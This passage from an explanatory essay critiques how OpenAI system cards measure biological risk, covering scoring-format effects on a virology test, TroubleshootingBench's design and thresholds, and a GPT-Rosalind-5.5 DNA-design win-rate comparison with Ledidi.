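Small choices in how a test is run can change the conclusion. On the multiple-choice version of a virology test that OpenAI used in the o3 report, o1 and o3 both scored 59%, which suggests no progress. When SecureBio, which created the test, required models to pick out every correct option, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%. Reed and colleagues could find the problem because OpenAI stated the format. OpenAI did not state how it handled ties in the head-to-head comparisons, so readers can't check the effect of that choice.

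### Later system cards and newer tests

The comparisons with experts appear in the o3-mini card of January 2025 but not in the next cards. OpenAI listed the same six chemical and biological tests for deep research and GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and none was a head-to-head comparison. The August 2025 card for GPT-5, which OpenAI treated as High in biology as a precaution, has five tests and no expert comparison. All three later cards still include the rubric-graded version of the long-form questions.

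OpenAI gave no reason for the change in any of these cards. The week-long sessions in which biologists answered questions with a model's help disappeared from the lists at the same time. OpenAI may have continued either exercise without publishing it.

A newer test, TroubleshootingBench, comes closer to measuring the help a beginner would need. Scientists with relevant PhDs wrote down 52 protocols they had used themselves, changing several steps if a protocol came from a publication. For each protocol, they wrote three questions that described a realistic mistake and the failed result, and the model has to work out what went wrong. In the egg-white example, a question might describe readings that vary between identical tubes, and the answer would be that someone shook the tubes and made bubbles.

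OpenAI had 12 other experts take the test and used the 80th-percentile score, 36.4%, as an indicative threshold. This is easier to interpret than a win rate against the top three answers because it shows how the model ranks among experts. But with only 12 people, the 80th percentile depends mainly on the third- and fourth-best scores, so one unusually good participant could change it. The test also has too few questions to separate similar models. The top-scoring model, gpt-5-thinking, beat o3 by one percentage point, or about one and a half questions out of 156.

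TroubleshootingBench has an answer key, so it doesn't rely on evaluators' preferences as the second premise does. It still doesn't test whether a beginner could describe the failure well enough to get the right answer, or whether they could carry out the repair.

OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) also uses win rates, but in a different form. It covers a model for life science research that only approved organisations can use. In one test, the model has to design DNA sequences that bind strongly to particular proteins involved in switching genes on and off, and its designs are compared with those from Ledidi, a free DNA-design program. The test has 50 tasks for each of 11 proteins, and other computer models score the designs by predicting how well they would bind.

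OpenAI set an 80% win rate over Ledidi as the threshold for significant DNA-design ability. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 fell well below it, but OpenAI still treated the model as High in biology overall. OpenAI doesn't explain why it chose 80%, but even a somewhat arbitrary threshold lets readers see whether a model has passed. The 2024 comparisons had no threshold; if they had used 80%, o1 would have reached it on ease of execution but not on accuracy or understanding.

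Ledidi is also a better opponent than a top expert's answer for measuring uplift. Anyone can already use Ledidi, so a win over it shows that the model offers something beyond an existing resource. A win over the expert's answer shows only that the model wrote something better than an answer most attackers could never have obtained. The automatic scoring also avoids evaluators' biases about length and style, but a predicted improvement in binding may not appear when someone makes the DNA and tests it.
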